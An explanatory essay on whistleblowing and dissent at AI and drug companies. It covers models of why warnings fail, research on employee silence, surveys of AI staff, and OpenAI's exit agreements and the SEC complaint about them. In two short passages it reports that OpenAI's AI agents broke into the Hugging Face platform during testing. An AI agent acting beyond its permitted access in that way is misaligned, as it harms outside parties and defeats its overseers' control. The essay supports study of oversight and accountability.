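# Whistleblowing and internal dissent in AI and biotech companies

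## What whistleblowing is and the path a warning takes

Whistleblowing occurs when a current or former member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing or danger within it to someone who may be able to act. The whistleblower might be an engineer at a company that trains AI models or a chemist at a drug maker, and the listener might be a director at the same company, a government inspector or a journalist. Both industries make products that few outsiders understand, so staff are often the first to see a safety problem and may for a while be the only ones who do.

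Much of the research on whistleblowing builds on a definition by the management scholars Near and Miceli. In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), they described whistleblowing as the disclosure by an organisation's present or past members of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations that may be able to act on them. In their account, whistleblowers have to tell somebody because they lack the authority to stop the practice themselves. A practice is "illegitimate" if it falls outside what the organisation's members and society accept that the organisation may do, and Near and Miceli concede that this depends on who is judging.

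European law is narrower. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report "breaches" in listed areas such as product safety and public health. A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of EU rules. The directive therefore doesn't cover reports of a danger that neither breaks a rule nor defeats a rule's purpose, a gap that matters a good deal for AI.

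Scholars have also disagreed about whether a complaint inside the company counts as whistleblowing. Some reserved the word for people who go public. Near and Miceli took the broader view, partly because nobody had the data to show that the two processes differ, and one case often includes both. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that half of the whistleblowers in their sample first reported internally, while at least 83% made their final report externally. They sampled well-known cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded, which would exclude an employee whose manager quickly fixed the problem. The shift from internal to external reporting is therefore probably weaker among whistleblowers in general, though they cite earlier research that found the same pattern.

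### Telling the terms apart

Internal dissent is open disagreement with a decision of one's own organisation, whether or not the decision broke a rule. An AI researcher who argues in a launch meeting that the model should wait another month is dissenting, and so is a statistician at a drug maker who argues for a larger trial. Neither has alleged wrongdoing. They become whistleblowers if they discover wrongdoing and tell someone who could act on it. For example, the researcher might report that the launch documents include a safety result nobody obtained, or the statistician might report that someone deleted the data of patients who fell ill.

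People can raise a warning through an internal channel, such as a manager, a compliance team, a hotline or a board committee. Telling a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator or the press is external disclosure. The EU directive divides this into "external reporting", which goes to a designated authority, and "public disclosure", which puts the information in the public domain. The law may therefore treat a statistician who writes to the drug regulator very differently from a researcher who calls a newspaper, though both have disclosed externally.

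Duty speech is a warning that someone gives as part of their ordinary job, such as when a safety tester files a failed test or a quality inspector at a drug plant rejects a contaminated batch. Near and Miceli noted that people in such roles may have an official duty to report and still face unofficial pressure to keep quiet. They mention a US Defense Department auditor who said he was transferred against his will after reporting a contractor's prices for aircraft parts. The term matters because employers have argued in court that duty speech earns no protection. Zuckerman Law's *Disclosures made in the course of performing one’s job duties are protected* links the popularity of this defence to *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, a 2006 US Supreme Court decision that denied government employees free-speech protection for statements made as part of their job. Where the argument succeeds, the people whom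 a company pays to find problems have the weakest claim to protection when they report one.

Retaliation is harm done to a person because she raised a concern. The EU definition includes omissions as well as acts, so a company can retaliate by not renewing her contract or by leaving her out of the meetings where her work is decided. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation.

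The word "because" makes that definition of retaliation difficult to apply. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers. That summer its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only orally, was the way he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Mikita Balesni, also fired, wrote that OpenAI faulted him for speaking too much to outside safety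 organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If Korbak is right, the episode involved duty speech, contact with an outside evaluator and retaliation, whereas OpenAI's account would make it ordinary discipline. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct because OpenAI has not said publicly exactly what the three did.

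An unhappy employee can also leave instead of speaking up. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and complaining in order to change it "voice". When an employee leaves, the company loses someone who knew where to look for problems. Loyalty affects the choice, since a person attached to the organisation will put off leaving and complain first. Whistleblowing is a form of voice, and it often starts from loyalty. Near and Miceli cite case studies in which the great majority of corporate whistleblowers thought of themselves as very loyal employees and went outside only after they had complained internally and been rebuffed and punished. Some people use both exit and voice. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and then criticised the company's pace in a magazine essay, as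 Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reported in October 2026. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving.

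### What AI and biotech companies share, and where they differ

For a worried employee, AI companies and drug makers are similar in that both depend on specialist knowledge. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. The few people who have seen the raw data from a clinical trial are in much the same position.

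Both industries also treat that knowledge as property. The law professor Sonia Katyal argued in a 2019 article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that proprietary algorithms are hard for outsiders to scrutinize and that the AI industry knows far more about its systems than the public does. Drug makers guard their unpublished compounds and manufacturing methods too. Delay also hurts companies in both industries. A drug's patent keeps running while the company tests the drug, and AI developers race one another. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of reporting by the news site Axios.

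The main difference is that drug makers have worked for decades under detailed safety law. In the United States, a company must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new drug, submit its trial data for review, and let inspectors into its plants. An employee who sees a colleague falsify a batch record can usually name the rule being broken and the agency that enforces it. She may still be ignored, but she can more easily explain what is wrong.

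An employee of an AI company often has no such rule to cite. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine safety evaluation shows that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. They judge it highly uncertain whether even this company has broken the law. Legislators have begun to write rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, but these rules cover much less than drug law does.

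### The skipped test

In a hypothetical case, a tester works at a frontier AI developer whose published safety policy promises to run certain dangerous-capability tests before every release. These tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and one of them checks whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Shortly after a release, the tester looks up the pathogen results to compare them with the next model's and finds an empty folder. A colleague explains that the schedule slipped and the team dropped the test. The company has not told anyone outside.

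No one has been harmed, and the model may be safe, but the test was how the company would have found out. At a drug maker, a missing toxicity study would leave a gap in the file that the regulator reads before approval. In this case there may be no such file and no regulator to read it, so the omission is likely to go uncorrected unless the tester or one of her colleagues says something.

### From noticing to a person who can act

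Near and Miceli divide a case like this into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity and then whether to punish the person who reported it. This model works well when the two parties deal with each other directly. But in a large company the tester and the executive who could order the test may never meet, and her warning has to get through five stages.

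For a warning to get through, someone first has to notice the problem. The tester found the gap only because she wanted the old numbers, and she then had to establish that the folder was empty because the test had been skipped, not because its results had been misfiled. Next she has to speak up, which many people in her place don't do because they are afraid or doubt it would help. The people who relay her message then have to pass it on accurately. If she tells her manager "we released without the pathogen test we promised", and he tells his director "there are some gaps in evaluation coverage", the director hears about a different problem that sounds much less serious. Near and Miceli cite research in which distance between the parties and the number of links in the chain both hindered upward communication.

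Someone then has to judge the warning serious. Part of this happens at triage, the first sorting of reports, where a person who may know little about pathogens decides who looks at each report and how seriously. Finally, the warning has to reach someone with the power to act, in this case by ordering the test now or withdrawing the model until the results are in.

Some warnings go directly to senior management. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. A spokesman told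 The New York Times that OpenAI took any security concerns seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. On the employees' account, the warning failed because the executives did not judge it serious enough to delay a release. Such stories need some care, since the public hears about warnings that came before a disaster but seldom about those that executives set aside without harm.

### The arithmetic

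Because a warning has to clear every stage, its chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(noticed) × P(spoken | noticed) × P(accurate | spoken) × P(judged serious | accurate) × P(reaches power | judged serious)

The upright bar means "given that", and each factor assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real problem exists and there is a 90% chance that someone notices it, a 40% chance that this person speaks, a 70% chance that the message arrives intact, a 60% chance that the listener judges it serious and an 80% chance that it then reaches someone who can act. The product, 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, is about 12%. At these rates, about seven in eight real problems never reach anyone who could fix them, even though four of the five stages are more likely than not to succeed.

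Speaking is the weakest stage in this example, so the natural place to start is getting more people to speak. Doubling the share who do, from 0.4 to 0.8, doubles the success rate to 24%, but only if the later stages don't get worse. If the extra reports overwhelm a triage team that has not grown, and the chance that it judges a real problem serious drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the success rate falls back to 12%. Even if everyone who noticed a problem spoke, losses at later stages would limit the success rate to about 30%.

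The factors also affect one another. Near and Miceli propose that people are more likely to speak when they expect it to change something. A company may therefore hear from more of its staff if it improves its triage, even without asking them to report, and may stop getting reports if it ignores a few.

A warning is more likely to get through when several people see the same problem, but the benefit is smaller if they all report to the same manager. If five testers each had an independent 12% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. But five people on one team share a manager and a triage desk, and a manager who softens one report will probably soften all five, so the real figure is likely to be well below 47%. A colleague who complains to the same manager may therefore help a tester less than a route to the board that bypasses that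 manager.

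## Why people who see a problem stay silent

Many employees notice a problem at work and never tell anyone who could fix it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. The researchers recruited from part-time MBA classes and told people what the study was about, so people with relevant experiences may have been more likely to volunteer. Many of the issues were also less serious than a skipped safety test, and the most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss.

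### Fear and futility

In *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (NYU Stern, 2015), the reason employees gave most often was fear that others would see them as complainers or troublemakers, which would damage relationships they valued. One man in information systems said he had raised a concern about policies and "was told to shut up". He would have pursued it, but couldn't risk his job. The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference.

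People feared a bad reputation as well as dismissal. This matters because a law that forbids a company from firing the tester who found the empty folder can't make her colleagues want her on their next project.

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) theorizes that this kind of withholding starts with managers and spreads through whole companies. According to a shorter version, *Sounds of Silence*, managers feel threatened by negative feedback, especially from subordinates, and many assume that employees are out for themselves and that the people at the top know best. Such managers seldom ask for criticism and get annoyed when they receive it. Employees talk this over and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

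Employees can greatly overestimate how risky or futile it is to speak up. If somebody disagrees in a meeting and later misses a promotion for an unrelated reason, colleagues may connect the two, and word may spread that the company punishes critics. If managers ignore a few suggestions, staff may conclude that they ignore all of them. These beliefs are hard to correct because people who hold them stay quiet and never find out how managers would have responded.

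A firing can discourage other employees from speaking up even when it is unclear whether it was retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The paper argues that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that remaining employees will take it as a warning. They may do so even if OpenAI's account is true, because they saw the order of events but not the evidence behind the decision.

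People can also learn to keep quiet without any bad experience at their current employer. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted and rarely examine. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions meant to help the company, and then used a survey to see how widely the beliefs applied. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's notes on the paper, lists five beliefs that added significantly to the explanation of silence:

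- The boss identifies with whatever you are criticising.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up will hurt you.

The belief that people need solid data before speaking up is a particular problem in safety work. The tester can't show that the model is dangerous without the test that the company skipped. If she also thinks it's wrong to go over her manager's head, a reporting line to the board won't help her much, even though companies set up such lines for cases where the manager is the obstacle.

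### Weighing the decision

One inequality can hold both fear and futility. A person reports if

pV + M > qL + e

Here p is the chance that her report changes the outcome, V is how much she values that change, and M is the guilt she would feel if she said nothing. The terms that weigh against reporting are the chance of retaliation (q), what she would lose by it (L), and the effort of reporting (e).

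Suppose the tester values getting the pathogen test run as much as $60,000 for herself, and would pay $10,000 to avoid the guilt of keeping quiet. The invented rates used earlier for the stages after speaking (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) give her report about a one-in-three chance of getting the test run. Speaking up is then worth about $20,000 + $10,000 = $30,000 to her. She expects a 20% chance of retaliation, which would cost her $200,000 in pay and prospects, and she values the effort of reporting at $2,000. Her expected cost is therefore $40,000 + $2,000 = $42,000, so she stays silent.

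The company could change her mind by halving the chance of retaliation to 10%, which would lower the right side to $22,000. It could also leave that risk unchanged but get better at acting on reports. If hers had a 60% chance of changing something, the left side would rise to $46,000 and she would report. But each change works less well when the other problem is severe. If she thought her report had only a 5% chance of changing anything, the company would have to reduce the risk of retaliation below 5.5% before she would report, compared with 14% if she thought the chance was one in three.

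These are all her own estimates. She may stay silent because she believes the company retaliates against one in five people who report problems, even if the real figure is one in twenty.

One objection is that hardly anyone does this sum. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, a later paper on the same taken-for-granted beliefs, points out that the usual approaches to silence assume people deliberately weigh the risks and the likely effect of speaking. If Detert and Edmondson are right, many people rule out speaking before they weigh either. The inequality is still a useful list of what might matter, but it probably makes silence look easier to cure than it is, because a statistic about how well the board treats people who report problems won't move someone who has never considered going to the board.

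### When several people know

The tester is probably not the only person who knows about the empty folder. In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of situation as a "volunteer's dilemma", in which several people could act, only one needs to, and each would prefer that someone else did it.

Suppose n people know. If at least one of them reports, everyone gets a benefit b, but whoever reports pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. A lone witness would report, since the benefit exceeds the cost. With two or more, the standard approach is to look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. Take the equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike and stays silent with probability s. Reporting yields b − c for certain. Silence yields b unless all n − 1 others are silent too, so it is worth b(1 − s^(n−1)) on average. People will only waver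 between the two if they are worth the same, which requires s^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n stay silent is s^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If reporting costs a fifth of what it gains each person, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

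People are less likely to report a problem when others have seen it too, because each relies on the others to speak up. This weakens the earlier calculation that five testers are much more likely than one to report a problem. That result depends on each of the five being as ready to speak up as she would be alone.

Real companies depart from Diekmann's assumptions in several ways, some of which make reporting more likely. He assumed that every witness has the same to lose and to gain, but a real team may include someone with savings, another job offer or an unusually strong conscience, and one such person is enough to get the problem reported. He also assumed that witnesses know how many others have seen the problem, which real employees may not. A tester will be more willing to report if she wrongly thinks she is the only one who knows, and less willing if she assumes that the safety team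 already knows.

The assumption that a single report is enough seems the least realistic. Managers can dismiss one complaint more easily than ten, and it is harder to retaliate against ten people. Speaking up becomes less risky as others join in, so the main difficulty may be going first.

Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic in September 2026, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly quit and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". In Diekmann's game, nobody else needs to act once one person has volunteered, but six people told the newspaper that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development. The parallel with the skipped test is loose, because these employees were objecting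 to a strategy rather than reporting a hidden breach. But many of them had evidently shared Coxon's view without saying so publicly.

### Thirty people who did report

People who reported anyway can describe some of what they feared. Beri and Baker assembled a dataset of 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries, with cases from 1978 to 2020. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. They usually spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work. Where the sources didn't settle a question, Beri and Baker gave a range, counting the unclear cases as "no" for the low end and "yes" for the high end.

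At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Beri and Baker were wary of this result because whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as high-minded. They checked each motive against other people's accounts and incentives, and also found a grudge in at least a third of cases and a financial motive in 27%. The main deterrents were loss of social standing, which weighed on 47–77% of the whistleblowers, fear of retaliation (43–83%), and doubt that anyone would act (40–83%). The ranges are too wide to rank the three, but concern about social standing looks at least as common as it did among the MBA students.

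The fears were reasonable. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment, and 20–30% were unjustly fired. Four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped the careers of 17–30%.

The inequality may explain why most people who first reported internally had gone outside the company by their last report. When a company ignores an internal report, the person who made it expects less from another, so a regulator or journalist looks better by comparison. If the company has also punished her, she has less to lose by going outside.

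The sample can't show how risky whistleblowing is for an ordinary employee, because it contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded. It may overstate the risk, because retaliation makes a case more newsworthy. For example, if 100 of 1,000 people who report problems suffer retaliation, and 15 of those 100 become famous but only 10 of the other 900 do, retaliation will appear in 60% of the famous cases even though the true risk is 10%. The sample could also understate the risk, since some companies may retaliate so effectively that the employee gives up and nobody hears of the case.

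The sample also can't show what stops people from reporting, since everyone in it reported. If the colleagues who kept quiet were no more afraid than the whistleblowers, fear doesn't explain why only some people reported. Beri and Baker looked for information on silent colleagues but found too little to publish.

Most of the whistleblowers a worried employee has heard of are famous, and many of them suffered for speaking up. If she judges her own risk by theirs, she will probably overestimate it.

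### What happens when the risk or the odds change

Two studies come closer to showing cause and effect. Both use natural experiments, in which an outside event affects some people but not others, so researchers can compare the two groups.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits. Losing one's job is among the most harmful forms of retaliation, and higher benefits reduce that harm, which makes L in the inequality smaller. When benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that the extra complaints were not mostly unfounded. The effect was concentrated in firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos expected retaliation to be more likely. These firms may also have more hazards to complain about, so the pattern is consistent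 with the fear explanation but doesn't quite prove it.

The other study is more relevant to futility. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers for hazards, issued press releases for penalties above a set threshold but not for those below it. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) used this rule to compare counties where a penalty led to a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty fell below the threshold. The data included more than a million tips to OSHA and 554 press releases from 2003 to 2023.

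After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%. The effect disappeared after about six months. There were only around 400 extra tips in total over that period, but Heese and Leonelli estimate that they led to 172 more inspections and 845 more recorded violations, and that the press releases prevented 144 injuries in the longer run.

Tips rose mainly after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and they rose more when a whistleblower had prompted the enforcement action. They rose only on topics related to the published violation. Workers therefore seem to have learned that they could report, that OSHA would act and what counted as a violation, though the study can't fully separate these three effects. Tips didn't rise significantly when no news outlet covered the release, presumably because few workers read a regulator's website.

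The increase was also concentrated in states with high rates of union membership, where workers have more protection from their employers. The inequality would predict this, because evidence that the regulator acts will persuade someone who is moderately afraid to speak up, but may not persuade someone who expects to lose her job.

Many people distrust regulators or don't know about government whistleblower programmes. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey of almost 4,000 employees in which about half thought regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies, and 59% thought their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a third of more than 1,000 Americans said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct, and over 40% had not heard of government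 whistleblower programmes. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject.

These findings probably predict the direction of the effects at AI companies better than their size. Unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of an AI researcher's pay. People who reported hazards to OSHA had a written safety rule and an inspector who could visit, while the tester with the empty folder may have neither.

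### What people inside AI companies report

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, advises AI company staff who are thinking of raising a concern. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI's founder Karl Koch described early results from a survey of employees at frontier developers. Roughly half of respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. None was confident that a government body would understand or act on a report. Over 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

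Doubt about one's own judgment hardly features in the classic research on silence, where employees mostly knew that something was wrong. AI staff often have no agreed standard for judging how serious a concern is. Koch said that a senior person in a safety role at one frontier developer rated this difficulty extremely high as a barrier, while junior staff frequently rated it lower. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, faced it in late 2022, when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He found the safety measures trivially easy to break but didn't know how worried to be, and he asked friends in AI safety before taking the matter to OpenAI's board. He noted that his position was easier than an employee's because he didn't depend on the company for income or equity.

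Of the respondents whose companies claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% didn't know it existed. Koch said some staff were unsure whether they were allowed to go to the board. He paraphrased one respondent as expecting subtle, indirect consequences for using the official channel, rather than open retaliation such as dismissal. This resembles the fear of a bad label that Milliken and colleagues found. Subtle retaliation would also be hard to prove in court.

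These answers are evidence that staff distrust the channels, but they don't establish that the channels fail. AIWI spread the survey through its own network as well as a public call, so people who already had concerns were probably more likely to answer. AIWI also campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection. Still, staff who don't know that a channel exists won't use it, however well it works.

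*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a more dramatic figure from a later survey. It found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and that 42% of those asked for a reason feared being blacklisted in the industry. This survey deserves less weight because a marketing agency, Movchan, ran it and because it asked about "safety, capability, or accuracy" together. Someone who let an inflated sales claim pass would therefore count towards the 82%.

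Better evidence may come from another AIWI survey, developed with Coventry University, which is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns staff have, how they evaluate those concerns and what keeps them from speaking. It also includes questions meant to identify respondents who don't work at these companies. AIWI has promised a report but had published no results by early December 2026.

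Some insiders try to reduce the risk of speaking out by staying anonymous. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people raised concerns about AI companies anonymously through journalists. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, though a sample of famous people would understate how common it is. Anonymity lowers the chance of retaliation only until the source is identified. One of AIWI's 16 cases concerns a version of ChatGPT that, according to press reports, OpenAI's security team had connected to staff messages, email and documents. The team compared news stories based on leaks with this material to work out which employees could have been the source.

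## How exit contracts, equity and visas discourage disclosure

An employee who decides to warn people under her own name has to consider the agreements she has signed. Confidentiality agreements are common in the tech industry, and some departing AI company staff have also had to choose between signing a stricter agreement and risking their shares.

### How the terms work together

Suppose the tester who found the empty folder resigns. The confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined forbids her from revealing what she learned at work, including that the folder was empty. But she could point out, without revealing a secret, that the company's published report on the new model contains no result from the pathogen test that its public safety policy promises.

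A confidentiality agreement would stop her from revealing what only insiders know, and a non-disparagement clause would also stop her from criticising the company, even with true and public facts.

A departing employee has little reason to accept such a clause, so companies often offer severance pay in return. A company can also threaten to cancel her vested equity, the share-based pay she has already earned by staying long enough. If it can do so, refusing to sign may cost her more than a year's salary. A company normally has to sue a critic to enforce a clause and persuade a judge that the clause is valid, but if it can cancel her equity, she has to sue to get it back.

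The company can also require her to keep the agreement itself secret. If a journalist asks about the missing test, she can't explain why she won't comment, and the journalist may conclude she has no complaint. Her former colleagues also don't find out what they will have to sign, so they can't object while they still have some bargaining power.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing employees with vested equity 60 days to sign a "general release". People who sign such a document normally give up the right to sue over past grievances, but OpenAI's version also contained a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a clause requiring employees to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". Another clause made anyone who broke the agreement liable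 for all damages OpenAI might incur, without limit.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers were occasional events arranged by OpenAI, and because the company was private, they were the only way staff could sell their shares. He would keep his shares but might not be able to sell them for years.

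Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, refused to sign. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, puts the equity he stood to lose at about $1.7 million, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* and AIWI put it at about $2 million. These figures are compatible, because $1.7 million rounds to $2 million and shares that nobody can freely trade have no exact price. Kokotajlo said the value was unclear but probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Since 85% of $2 million is $1.7 million, the $2 million figure may also be his family's net worth, mistaken for his equity.

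He seems to have risked this money but not lost it, since OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

The day after Vox's first story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, writing that the provision should never have been in any document and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because executives often sign papers without reading them closely. But OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the story.

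On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to CNBC, the company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, except where a clause was mutual, binding the company too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

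Outsiders could not easily check who was free to speak. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had publicly reported their release. The estimate came from an incomplete list of people who had left, not a count of signatures. One former employee commented that some people might be staying quiet because OpenAI's email had ended the ban on disparagement but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. This person had asked for permission before telling anyone about the release. Another commenter noted that the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, which left the legal force of an email unclear.

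That second commenter, who later worked at METR, gave a reason to doubt that the clause silenced everyone who signed it. The commenter had assumed that it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and couldn't recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting a decision. In the commenter's experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements prevented more safety criticism, because most such criticism relies on something seen inside the company. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the tester's case. Her best evidence is the empty folder, which a confidentiality agreement would stop her from mentioning even if she had never signed a non-disparagement clause.

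### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, a letter on behalf of one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate the company's agreements. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), their lawyers alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up the rewards Congress offers for tips.

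Grassley (2024), a US senator, wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had requested such consent since 2023 and whether OpenAI had granted it. Altman replied on social media that OpenAI wanted staff to feel comfortable raising concerns. He said that in May it had voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Five other senators had asked whether OpenAI would also give up the power to keep critics out of tender offers. OpenAI didn't answer that question and replied only that it would not cancel vested equity.

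The complaint relied largely on SEC Rule 21F-17. The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for this purpose, with an exception for some information from legal representation. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff may also talk to them without asking the company's lawyers.

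The SEC has interpreted "impede" broadly. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff waive their right to whistleblower awards. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explains that the agreements broke the rule even if Foot Locker had never enforced the waiver or deterred anyone. The rule also applies to privately held companies, as OpenAI was in 2024. The SEC (2023) brought a similar case against one such company, the energy and technology firm Monolith Resources. Some lawyers question whether the SEC had the authority to write such a broad rule, but National Law Review's *Still More Whether SEC Exceeded Its Authority Adopting Rule 21F-17* cites a New York federal court that rejected one argument that it didn't.

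The rule covers only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. The tester could use it if the company had told investors that it tested every model for pathogen risks, because she could then report that it had misled them. If the company had said this only to the public, her claim would be much weaker. A statistician at a listed drug maker who found that managers had hidden deaths in a clinical trial would have a stronger case, since the deaths would plainly matter to shareholders. But the rule wouldn't protect either of them if they went to a journalist or an outside safety evaluator.

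The penalties can also be small. About 148 Foot Locker employees signed the agreements, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026), a note for corporate lawyers, so the fine came to roughly $1,000 per signature. Foot Locker had removed the waiver before the SEC contacted it, which may have kept the fine low, but a fine of that size would be negligible for a frontier developer.

### Unsold shares

Even without a gagging clause, an employee with a lot of unsold shares has more to lose by speaking out. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Employees who report their pay may not be typical, but a few years at this rate would leave many engineers with most of their wealth in one company.

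Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 in shares. He told Roytburg (2026, *I'm just stuck*) that they made up a huge proportion of his net worth and that he couldn't sell them until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period had passed.

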